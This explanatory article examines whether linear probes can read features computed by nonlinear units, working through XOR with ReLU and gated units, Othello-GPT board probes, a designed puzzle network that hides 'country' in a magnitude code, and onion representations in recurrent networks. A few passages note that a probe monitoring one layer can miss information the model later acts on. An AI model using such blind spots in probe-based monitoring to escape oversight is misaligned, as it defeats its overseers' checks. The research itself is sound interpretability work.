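# Whether linear probes detect features computed by nonlinear units in neural networks

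## Linear probes, nonlinear units and the point at which a probe reads

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal numbers to test whether a weighted sum of them predicts some property of the input. A typical probe takes the numbers inside a language model after it has processed a sentence and predicts whether the sentence mentions a country. Probes take little compute, and researchers use them widely to study and monitor networks. But a network does much of its work through nonlinear units, whose outputs no weighted sum of their inputs can reproduce, so it is unclear how much a linear probe can detect about those outputs. The answer depends a good deal on where in the network the probe reads, and two small units computing one logical function show why.

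### Units, blocks and the residual stream

A unit, often called a neuron, is the smallest nonlinear element of an artificial neural network. In its basic form, it computes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The output is the unit's activation on that input. "Activation" can also mean the vector of these outputs at one point in the network. The simplest widely used nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

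Without a nonlinear function between its layers, a deep network could compute only what a single linear layer can. The chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, explains that two linear layers in sequence are equivalent to one linear layer whose weight matrix is the product of theirs.

Many language models use smoother functions. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Swish multiplies z by a logistic sigmoid, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Both behave roughly like a ReLU with a rounded corner. Gated units, which differ more from ReLU units, compute two weighted sums of the same inputs, usually pass one through a nonlinear function, and multiply the two. With input vector x and weight vectors w and v, a SwiGLU unit outputs Swish(w·x) × (v·x). A GEGLU unit uses GELU instead of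 Swish, and a bilinear unit omits the function and outputs (w·x) × (v·x).

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, trained models of equal size with each kind of unit and measured how well they filled in missing stretches of text. After 524,288 training steps, the log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU. The bilinear version also beat ReLU, at 1.648. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement, but later models adopted gated units. According to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families use SwiGLU. The Gemma configuration in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) uses GEGLU. Units in current language models therefore often contain a product.

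These units sit in the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, while MLP blocks transform each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each block reads from the stream through a linear map and writes back to it through another.

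An MLP block expands its input and then contracts it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the block's contribution as W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. W₁ turns the stream vector x into a much longer list of weighted sums, σ transforms each sum nonlinearly, and W₂ maps the results back to the size of the stream. Elhage and colleagues put the usual ratio at four units per dimension of the stream. Shazeer's baseline has this ratio, with 3,072 units for a vector of 768 numbers. The gated versions had 2,048 units because a gated block needs a third weight matrix and Shazeer held the parameter count constant.

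Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the preceding blocks contain a hundred times as many units as the residual stream has dimensions. The units' contributions to the stream therefore have to overlap, a form of storage called superposition.

### What a linear probe measures

A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a country", whose value a network may compute, store or use. To probe for a yes/no feature, a researcher runs the network on labelled inputs and records the vector of activations, h, at one chosen point. The researcher then keeps the network's own weights fixed and fits the probe's weights w and bias c so that the score w·h + c is high when the feature is present and low when it is absent. A logistic function turns the score into a probability. With more than two classes, the probe has one such score per class, and a softmax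 function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared linear probes to thermometers that measure a network at many points without affecting it. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so a poor result does not come from getting stuck in a misleading local optimum.

A probe should be judged by its performance on held-out examples, which were not used to fit it. Given enough activations as inputs, a classifier can fit even random labels on its training examples, and Alain and Bengio warn that a probe's readings would then mean nothing. Researchers usually report held-out accuracy, which is the share of correct answers, or the AUC, which is the probability that a random input with the feature gets a higher score than a random input without it, counting ties as half. The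 AUC is 0.5 at chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. The two measures can differ widely. For example, if one sentence in ten mentions a country, a probe that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 90% and an AUC of 0.5.

A feature is linearly readable at a point in the network if a linear probe predicts it accurately there. If the activations contain the feature but no linear probe predicts it well, the feature is nonlinearly encoded at that point. A nonlinear probe, which can multiply or threshold activations or use its own hidden layer, may still recover it. The researcher then needs controls to rule out the possibility that the probe computed the feature itself.

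How well a linear probe can read information from a layer depends more on how the information is arranged than on how much there is. Alain and Bengio start from a basic result of information theory. Each layer is computed from the one before, so it can't hold more information about the input than that layer did. Yet their probes mostly improved with depth. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, probes for the image's category were wrong on 99% of validation images at the input, 77% about halfway through and 31% near the end. However, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that empirical studies consistently find stronger linear representations in intermediate layers than in the final one, and lists the reason as an open problem.

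Alain and Bengio also tested which steps make the classes easier for a linear probe to separate. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, they put probes before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step. Even when the network was untrained and its weights were random, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% along the network. The largest single drop came at the first ReLU.

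### Five places to read around one block

"Layer 12" is therefore too coarse an address for a probe. Around a single MLP block there are five natural places to take a reading:

1. the block input x, which is the residual stream as the block receives it;
2. the weighted sums W₁x + b₁, before the nonlinear function;
3. the unit outputs u = σ(W₁x + b₁), after it (in a gated block, after the multiplication);
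4. the block output W₂u + b₂, back at the size of the stream;
5. the residual stream after the block, x + W₂u + b₂.

The step from the block input x to the weighted sums is linear, so it cannot make a feature newly readable by a linear probe. A probe on the weighted sums computes a weighted sum of weighted sums of x, which is itself a weighted sum of x, so a probe on the block input could have done the same. Likewise, because the projection W₂ is linear, a linear probe on the unit outputs can read anything that one on the block output can. The reverse is often false, because W₂ maps thousands of numbers into a smaller space and loses some combinations of them. A feature can therefore become newly readable within the block only at the nonlinear function or, in a gated block, at the multiplication.

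This argument is slightly oversimplified. Transformers usually rescale the residual stream before each block reads it, by a factor that depends on the input, so the first step is linear only up to that factor. The argument also concerns the best possible probe. A real probe learns from limited data and may do better at one point because the useful direction stands out more there. This is presumably why Alain and Bengio saw error fall at nearly every probe in the trained digit network, including some placed right after a purely linear step.

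The five places also differ in whether their individual numbers belong to particular units. At the weighted sums and the unit outputs, each number belongs to one unit, because the nonlinear function acts on each separately. The stream's individual coordinates don't correspond to units in this way. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the entire stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior.

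### XOR with two units

One example is the exclusive-or function, XOR. It takes two inputs, a and b, each either 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

A linear probe that reads the inputs directly cannot compute XOR. Suppose that weights p and q and a bias c gave a positive score exactly when XOR is true. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) would have scores p + c and q + c, both positive, so their sum, p + q + 2c, would be positive. The inputs (0,0) and (1,1) would have scores c and p + q + c, neither positive, so their sum could not be positive. But that sum is also p + q + 2c, which is a contradiction.

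A linear probe that answers "yes" whenever a + b exceeds 0.5 gets three of the four cases right and only (1,1) wrong. But if the four cases are equally common, the equality of those two totals forces the AUC of every linear score to exactly 0.5, so this probe ranks the cases no better than chance despite its 75% accuracy. *Deep Feedforward Networks* works out the best least-squares fit, which has weights of zero and outputs 0.5 in every case.

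The chapter then solves the problem with two ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

XOR = h₁ − 2h₂

| a | b | Sum for unit 1: a + b | Sum for unit 2: a + b − 1 | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe cannot read the correct answer from the two weighted sums alone. Both sums depend on the inputs only through a + b. As a + b goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the correct answer goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so no linear function of the sums can match it. The weighted sums also contain less information than the inputs, since they are the same for (0,1) and (1,0).

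The ReLU changes only one number in the table, the −1 in the first row, which becomes 0. Without the ReLU, all four cases lie on one straight line in the plane of the two sums. The ReLU moves the case (0,0) off that line, so a linear probe with weights 1 and −2 recovers XOR exactly.

On these inputs, h₁ equals a + b and h₂ is the AND function, true only when both inputs are true, so XOR equals a + b − 2·AND. Suppose the residual stream holds a and b along separate directions, and the block writes only h₂ back, along a new direction. A linear probe on the block output has access only to AND and classifies XOR correctly in three of the four cases. A linear probe on the residual stream has access to a, b and AND, and reads XOR perfectly. If the block instead writes back only h₁, it adds just a second copy of a + b to the stream. A linear probe there cannot read XOR, so a researcher who probed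 only the stream would miss that XOR was exactly readable at the unit outputs one step earlier.

A single gated unit can compute some features that a single ReLU unit cannot, such as XOR. A ReLU unit's output never falls as its weighted sum rises, so a threshold on the output is equivalent to a threshold on a weighted sum of the inputs. No such threshold separates XOR. A bilinear unit multiplies two weighted sums, and if both are a − b, the product (a − b)² equals XOR in all four cases. A SwiGLU unit with the same weights outputs 0 when the inputs agree and about 0.73 or 0.27 when they differ, so a threshold between 0 and 0.27 separates the two cases. In a model with gated units, one unit may therefore output a feature that no linear probe can read from the block input.

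### Three questions in one

The question of whether linear probes detect what nonlinear units compute has at least three meanings, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different versions of it.

The question can mean whether a probe can read a single unit's own output. If that output is among its inputs, the probe trivially can, however complicated the unit's function is, because a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on all the others is enough. This is little evidence that a probe could read the output from the residual stream, where the unit's contribution overlaps with those of many others.

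The question can also be whether a probe can read a feature that several units compute jointly, as the two ReLU units do with XOR. This is disputed because it depends on whether some weighted sum of the unit outputs gives the feature, and on whether the projection back to the stream preserves it. One reason to expect that a probe can read such features is that much of a transformer also reads the stream linearly. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that any feature the network decodes through a linear map must occupy the same linear subspace in every context. But a later MLP block applies nonlinear units to what it reads, so it can use a feature in a form that no single weighted sum recovers. In an example from the same paper, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual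 linear output stage. The model reached about 95% validation accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%.

The remaining sense concerns features for which the network has the ingredients but no unit has yet combined them. At the block input in the XOR example, a and b are both present, and XOR is present only in the sense that it can be computed from them. A linear probe for XOR fails there, although a small nonlinear probe succeeds. One can say that the linear probe misses information the network holds, or that it correctly indicates that the network has not yet computed XOR. That disagreement is partly about words, but it matters to someone who monitors a model at one layer, because a later block may combine the ingredients and the model may act on the result. Barez and colleagues consider it an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from low accuracy that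 a network does not encode a property.

Three positions have formed around the two disputed senses:

- Linear probes find the features that matter, because a network communicates largely through linear maps and has to put what it uses into a form that those maps can read.
- Linear probes can miss a feature that matters, because a network may hold it in nonlinear form, or only as uncombined ingredients, until a later layer makes it linearly readable.
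- Probe accuracy does not show what a network computes, because a probe can pick up a correlate of the feature, or a combination of activations that no later layer uses.

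## The case that linear probes find the features that matter

Every unit in an MLP block reads the residual stream through a weighted sum. If a feature lies along one direction in the stream, any later unit can read it by giving that direction a large weight, and so can a linear probe.

### Why training would put features along directions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the best-known version of this argument. It defines a linear representation as one in which each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature (x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …). The features can be nonlinear functions of the input, and almost certainly are, as long as the step from the features to the activation vector is linear. A linear probe could therefore detect the results of nonlinear units without reproducing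 their computation.

Elhage and colleagues give several reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. A unit that matches its input against a template outputs a larger number for a better match, so its output is already a linear measure of the match. A unit in the next layer can then select that feature in a single step, which it could not do if the feature were represented nonlinearly. Directions may also help a network learn from less data, because what it learns about a direction in one context carries over to others. Finally, linear maps make up the vast majority of a network's arithmetic.

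Writing a XOR b along its own direction saves more units as more later computations use it. Suppose the stream holds a, b and many other yes/no features, and for each of 500 of those other features, c, the network must compute whether a XOR b and c are both true. If an earlier block has used two ReLU units to write XOR along its own direction, each result takes one more unit, ReLU(XOR + c − 1), for a total of 502. Without that direction, each result takes two units, as in ReLU(a + b + 2c − 2) − 2·ReLU(a + b + 2c − 3), for a total of 1,000.

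Elhage and colleagues also consider a network that packs two numbers nonlinearly into one. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z stores x rounded down to one of Z levels and uses the space between levels for y. Even with only three levels, this kept more of the two numbers than simple linear schemes such as averaging them. But by their count, packing and unpacking took 36 units before the scheme began to outperform linear ones. The functions are also nearly discontinuous, which may make them hard to learn, and the network has to unpack the numbers before it can compute with them in the usual way. They conclude that networks probably don't use such schemes widely, but they call that an intuition and list it among their open questions.

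### An attempt to derive linear readability from the architecture

Saurez and colleagues try to prove this expectation. They assume a transformer whose layers add their outputs to the residual stream and use the same weights at every position. They also assume that the network passes information on through linear maps, and they name two: the map attention uses to copy content from one token to another, and the unembedding, which turns the final stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They call a feature "communicable" if it occurs in more than one context and such a map can recover its value.

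A feature that a linear map reads with weights w occupies the same subspace in every context. If two contexts give the same reading, their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w, so the relevant part of the activations depends on w and not on the context.

The theorem doesn't establish the general claim, because a communicable feature is linearly readable by definition. An argument from capacity comes closer to establishing it. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens cannot have 50,000 perpendicular directions in a stream of about 4,000 dimensions. Saurez and colleagues argue that the most efficient arrangement builds each token's direction from shared ones, such as "mammal" or "European", which the final stream vector has to contain. This gives a reason to expect linear features just before the output, but a weaker reason to expect them in intermediate layers.

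Their experiments are more informative. When they trained transformers on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear output stage, a linear probe failed in some runs, as described above. In other runs, which differed only in their random starting point, the network arranged the numbers in a circular pattern and the linear probe succeeded. A feature seems to need a linearly readable form when a linear layer reads it, but when a nonlinear layer reads it, its form can depend on the random starting point. This supports the case for linear probes on features that a linear output layer reads, but not on features read by the units of an MLP block, which are nonlinear.

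In another test, Saurez and colleagues did not fit a probe. They took the activations for a class name such as "France", subtracted the average over all class names, and used the result as a direction for classifying phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA3-8B, this gave 83% accuracy with five countries, 84% with six classes of animal and 52% with six emotions. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best attention head for each task. In the much smaller GPT-2 Small, accuracy was 25% for animals and at the chance level of 17% for emotions.

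### Readability and depth

Long before this theory, Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes and found that they predict an image's category better at deeper layers. They attribute this to the last layer, which is itself a linear classifier. Training directly pushes only that layer's input to become linearly separable, so separability in earlier layers is a by-product. They were still surprised by how regularly separability increased with depth in both Inception v3 and ResNet-50.

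Alain and Bengio also used probes to find layers that did nothing useful. They built a 128-layer network for handwritten digits and gave it a shortcut past the first half. The network learned the task, but the probes found no useful signal in the bypassed layers, even though the weights there were not zero. In both experiments, however, they probed for the same categories that the network had to output. Those categories have to be linearly readable by the end, so the fact that they become easier to read with depth is weak evidence about the many other features that a network computes along the way.

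Later work extended probing to such features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a probe by Hewitt and Manning that linearly transforms the activations to recover the distances between words in a sentence's grammatical tree. It also reports that Agarwal and colleagues probed a 28-layer model for truthfulness, sycophancy, refusal and other properties, and got the best results at the 15th layer. Readability for these features therefore rises and then falls. One plausible explanation is that the network assembles them midway for later layers to use, then uses the space to predict the next token. That would fit the argument from later readers. The survey also notes that the main mathematical results on linear representations apply only to the last layer, so they cannot explain this peak.

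### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The claim that networks represent features as directions is known as the linear representation hypothesis. According to the survey, the number of papers that use the term grew from 5 by the end of 2022 to 612 by December 2025, and many of them assume the hypothesis in order to justify linear methods. The survey takes from Lewis Smith a distinction between two versions:

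- The strong hypothesis holds that all features a network uses are linear directions.
- The weak hypothesis holds that some of them are.

The strong version is probably false, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because it covers only some features, and a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of them. It is also too weak to justify trust in any particular probe. For example, the survey reports that Merullo and colleagues found a linear relation between countries and their capitals but not between companies and their chief executives. They link the difference to how often the paired names occur together in the training data.

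The argument from later readers supports an intermediate claim, that features many later units read directly are linear. To make such claims testable, the survey proposes that researchers specify the model, layer, feature and data, and say whether they mean that a linear probe can read the feature or that the network uses what the probe reads. Researchers have tested both kinds of claim on Othello-GPT, a small transformer that at first looked like a counterexample.

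### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs of their color on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the mover's own discs, and the trapped discs then change color. The current board is therefore a complicated, nonlinear function of the past moves.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves. The network was never shown a board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorization could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

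Li and colleagues then probed the residual stream for whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, while their error on the untrained network stayed above 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

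They also showed that the network used this representation. They adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output for one tile changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, where the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

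In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) examined the same trained network with different labels. They classified each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was more accurate than the nonlinear probe had been with the old ones.

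| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the start of the stream | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The original linear probes failed for the same reason that a linear probe fails on XOR. Whether a disc is black depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is Black. The disc is black if both are true or both are false, which is the opposite of XOR. The size of the error also fits this explanation. About 53% of tiles are empty, so a probe that recognized every empty tile and guessed the color of every disc would be right about 76% of the time.

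The new directions also made it easier to change the network's predictions. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the stream at each layer. The network's predictions then had 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the change. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc gave 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73. Adding one vector per layer did at least as well as the earlier method, which needed repeated small adjustments guided by the nonlinear probe.

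Other work suggests that the result is not specific to one network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found a linear board representation, even in a single-layer model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven families of language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports up to 99% accuracy in an unsupervised test of whether they could identify positions on the board. This is stronger evidence that different architectures represent the board than that they represent it linearly.

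### A badly chosen label can look like a nonlinear encoding

When a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds, the network may represent the feature nonlinearly, or it may linearly represent a closely related feature that the researcher hasn't thought of. For example, someone watching a game would naturally label the pieces black and white. For a network that predicts both players' moves, "mine" and "yours" are simpler labels because the same rules then apply on every turn.

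Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a unit that tracks the square of the distance between two objects. One could describe this unit as a nonlinear representation of distance or as a linear representation of squared distance. If researchers may change the label until a linear probe works, almost any encoding counts as linear, which makes the case for linear probes harder to refute, perhaps too hard.

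In Othello-GPT, the probe's accuracy is not the only evidence for the new labels. Adding the probe's directions to the network's activations changed the predicted moves as expected. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's, so the same division appears in parts of the network that were not probed. Without such evidence, a relabeling deserves much less confidence. A researcher who has only the wrong label will still see the probe fail, and the failure won't indicate which label is right.

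### Features with few readers

The argument from later readers is strongest for features like the state of the board, which bears on nearly every prediction. It is much weaker for intermediate results that the network uses once or in only a few units. Suppose the network needs "a XOR b, and c" for just one feature c. Writing XOR along its own direction and then combining it with c takes three units, while computing the result directly takes two, which reverses the earlier comparison. In the direct version, both units output 0 whenever c is false. On those inputs, no linear probe on the stream or on the unit outputs can detect whether a XOR b is true, even though the network computes a result that depends on it.

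There is less reason to expect features to be represented linearly when the part of the network that reads them is nonlinear. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem may not cover features that affect attention scores, because the network computes those scores by multiplying two sets of activations. Elhage and colleagues say that packing features nonlinearly might be useful if a network stores something across many layers before using it. A further question is whether a unit that reads a weighted sum also needs each feature in that sum to be separately readable.

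Even Othello-GPT predicts some legal moves before it has computed the full board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probes read all 64 tiles correctly with the first layer at which the network's predicted moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often all legal at an earlier layer than the board was readable, and this became more common toward the end. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these positions, so the network was still using it. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network also has simpler ways to find a legal move late in the game, perhaps by combining "empty" with features such as whether a tile is surrounded by the player's own discs. They did not probe for those features, and their board probes were less accurate in the same late positions.

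## The case that a linear probe can miss a feature until a later layer

The argument from later readers is weakest when those readers are nonlinear. A network can then hold a feature at one layer in a form that a linear probe cannot read, and convert it to a readable form at the next. In 2026 BlueDot, an organization that runs courses on AI safety, published a small network in which this happens and invited people to work out how.

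### The puzzle network

The network in BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* answers eight yes/no questions about a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or contains a person's name. A pretrained language model with fixed weights first turns the text into a vector of 384 numbers. A five-layer network of ReLU units then computes eight probabilities from that vector. BlueDot designed the network so that after one hidden layer of 64 units, called layer L, seven of the features each have their own direction and the eighth does not. More than a hundred contestants found the eighth feature and explained its geometry, as the puzzle required.

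The feature is "country". One solver fitted linear probes at successive layers and found that they detected country with 99% accuracy just before layer L, 43% at layer L and 96% just after it. The other seven features stayed above 97% at layer L. A nonlinear probe at layer L detected country with 96% accuracy, about as well as the finished network does, so the information was there all along. Another solver measured AUC at layer L and got 0.487 for country with a linear probe and 0.987 with a nonlinear one. (The write-ups number the layers differently. Some call layer L the second hidden layer and others the output of the third ReLU, apparently because some count from zero.)

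### A one-number version of the code

The geometry is easiest to see if layer L is reduced to a single coordinate, q. Let q be +1 or −1 when the text mentions a country and +2 or −2 when it does not, and let the sign be positive when the text mentions a food. If the four combinations are equally common, they look like this:

| Food | Country | q | q² | ReLU(q) | ReLU(−q) | Sum of the two units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
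| yes | yes | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| yes | no | +2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| no | yes | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| no | no | −2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A linear probe can detect food from the sign of q. It cannot detect a country, because q averages 0 both with a country and without one. The AUC compares each country text, where q is −1 or +1, with each text that has no country, where q is −2 or +2. Both country values are above −2 and below +2, so the country text scores higher in two of the four comparisons, and the AUC is exactly 0.5. Reversing the sign of the probe's weight gives the same AUC.

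As with XOR, accuracy can look better than this, since the rule "country if q is above −1.5" is right in three of the four cases. But the usual fitting procedure does not find that rule. Changing a logistic probe's weights slightly from zero improves the fit only if the two classes have different averages. Here the averages are equal, and because the fitting problem is convex, zero weights are the best fit. In practice, a probe ends up with small weights that reflect chance patterns in the training examples, which is presumably why the solvers' accuracies were somewhat below 50%.

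Squaring q makes country linearly detectable, because q² is 1 with a country and 4 without. The next layer can achieve a similar result with two ReLU units that compute ReLU(q) and ReLU(−q). Their sum is the absolute value |q|, so a linear probe on their outputs can detect country perfectly with the score 1.5 − |q|. Their difference is q, so a linear probe can still detect food too.

### Two descriptions of the same geometry

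Some solvers wrote that the network stores country as a magnitude along the food direction. Others wrote that it stores country as an XOR with food, which seems to conflict with the first description.

In the one-number version, these are the same thing. Let f be +1 if the text mentions a food and −1 if it does not. Let x be +1 if exactly one of food and country is present and −1 otherwise. Then q = 1.5f + 0.5x in all four cases, so the coordinate encodes food as a large step and the XOR of food and country as a small one. A country is present exactly when f and x differ, so recovering it takes a second XOR. Squaring q computes this XOR, because q² = 2.5 + 1.5fx, and fx is −1 when a country is present and +1 when it is not.

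The XOR describes how the network stores the feature, not what the label means. One solver checked whether "country" was an AND, OR or XOR of two other labels. The best match across 63 tests was 51.2%, no better than chance. Food and country were also independent in the data, so the network was not relying on a correlation between them.

The same solver arrived at the magnitude description by elimination. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer average gave 49.5% accuracy. The overall length of the activation vector was informative, but its AUC of 0.79 was well below the nonlinear probe's. The solver then tried a quadratic probe, which adds squares and pairwise products of the inputs to the usual weighted sum. This probe reached an AUC of 0.97 using only the eight directions along which the activations vary most, a restriction that kept the number of products small.

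A quadratic probe is easier to interpret than a general nonlinear one, because its squares and products can be rewritten as a sum of squares along perpendicular axes. Each axis has a coefficient, its eigenvalue, that gives the strength and sign of its effect. One eigenvalue was negative and more than three times as large in magnitude as any other, so the score for country fell as the activations moved away from the center in either direction along its axis. That axis pointed nearly the same way as the linear probe for food, with a cosine similarity of 0.87. The square of the food probe's output alone predicted country with an AUC of 0.976. A solver who preferred the XOR description instead multiplied the relevant coordinate by the sign for food, which raised accuracy from 43% to 93%.

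One axis is a slight simplification. A third solver compressed the 64 activations to two learned coordinates and predicted country with 97% accuracy, compared with 95% using one coordinate. In this plane, texts that mention a country lie near the center and the rest lie farther out, while the direction from the center indicates both food and sentiment. Projecting the points in this plane onto a line gives roughly the food axis.

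A better label made the linear probe work in Othello-GPT. Relabeling helps only partly in the one-number version here, where a linear probe for "exactly one of food and country" has an AUC of 0.75. There is also less reason to relabel, because "country" is one of the eight answers the network has to give, whereas "black" was a human observer's description of the Othello board.

### How the linear copy disappears and returns

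A probe might find this pattern even if the network ignored it. To test whether the network used it, the third solver moved activations toward or away from the center of the plane without changing the other 62 dimensions. Moving activations inward for texts without a country changed the network's answer to "country" in 82% of cases, and moving them outward for texts with a country changed it to "no country" in 99%. The other seven answers changed in about 1% of cases. When the solver gave every text the same average position in the plane, accuracy on country fell to 50%, so the rest of layer L held no copy of the country information that the network could use. Another solver used distributed alignment search to find the coordinate to change and also flipped the network's answers.

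The third solver also found that a linear probe still detects country well on the weighted sums of layer L, before the ReLU. Nearly all of that signal is in 53 units whose weighted sums are negative for almost every text. A linear probe on those 53 units reached 98%, while one on the other 11 reached only 48%. The ReLU turns the negative sums into zeros, which erases the linear copy. The copy based on distance is present before the ReLU and remains after it.

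In Alain and Bengio's digit network, the first ReLU made the classes much easier to separate. In this case, however, a ReLU makes a feature harder to read, and two probes only one operation apart give opposite results.

The next layer rebuilds the linear copy in much the same way that the two units compute |q|. Each of its 16 most important units for country outputs zero on one side of a line across the plane and rises steadily on the other. The units rise outward in different directions, so their sum approximates distance from the center.

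### What a designed example can establish

The puzzle shows that a network can fully represent a feature at a layer, and depend on it for its answers, even when a good linear probe at that layer performs at chance. Someone who monitored only layer L would wrongly conclude that the network had discarded the information.

This example is very weak evidence of how often a linear probe misses a feature until a later layer. BlueDot introduces the puzzle by saying, "Most neural networks represent features linearly in their activations. Ours doesn't." Each layer of the network also replaces the previous vector, so a ReLU can erase a linear copy of a feature. In a transformer, blocks only add to the residual stream, so a linear feature stays there unless a later block cancels it.

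Probing every layer of the puzzle network would have revealed the country feature hidden at layer L, since country is linearly readable both before and after that layer. If each layer depends only on the one before, a feature that becomes readable again must have been present in between. This inference is weaker in a transformer, because attention can bring the feature back from another token. Probing every layer also doesn't help someone who needs to know what the network holds before a later layer makes it readable.

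Some evidence suggests that magnitude codes are uncommon for the features people usually probe. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared probes on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Linear probes did almost as well when every activation vector was rescaled to the same length, while probes given only the length were near chance. This is evidence against codes based on total length, but weaker evidence against a code like the puzzle's, which uses magnitude along one axis. The comparison also used concepts that linear probes could already read, so a fair test would need to use features that linear probes fail to find.

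### Magnitude codes that ordinary training produced

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a magnitude code that nobody had designed. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single state vector at each step. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. Networks with state vectors of 48 to 1,024 numbers all learned the task, repeating at least 95% of sequences exactly.

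They first expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace, a set of directions in the state. To test this, they searched for such subspaces, replaced the contents of some with those from another sequence, and checked whether the network produced exactly the sequence expected from the swap. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighboring tokens. Both methods worked on large networks and failed on the smallest.

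The update rule of the networks, gated recurrent units, suggested another explanation. At each step, the new state is (1 − z) times the old state plus z times a new vector, where z is a set of learned gates between 0 and 1. In the largest network, individual gates shut sharply at different positions, which gave each position its own part of the state. In a small one, all the gates closed gradually together, so each new token entered the same space at a smaller scale than the one before.

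With made-up scales, the state after three tokens might be e₁ + 0.1e₂ + 0.01e₃, where each e is the vector for a token. The first token's term is the largest, so the output layer can identify that token. The network outputs it, receives it back as the next input and subtracts its vector from the state. The second token's term is now the largest, and the process repeats. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network must remove each token to read the next, like peeling an onion.

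To test the idea, they replaced a token by adding the difference between the new token's vector and the old one's, scaled according to position. The table gives the share of replacements that produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Method of replacement | State size 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
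| Linear subspace for each pair of neighbors | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude that depends on position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

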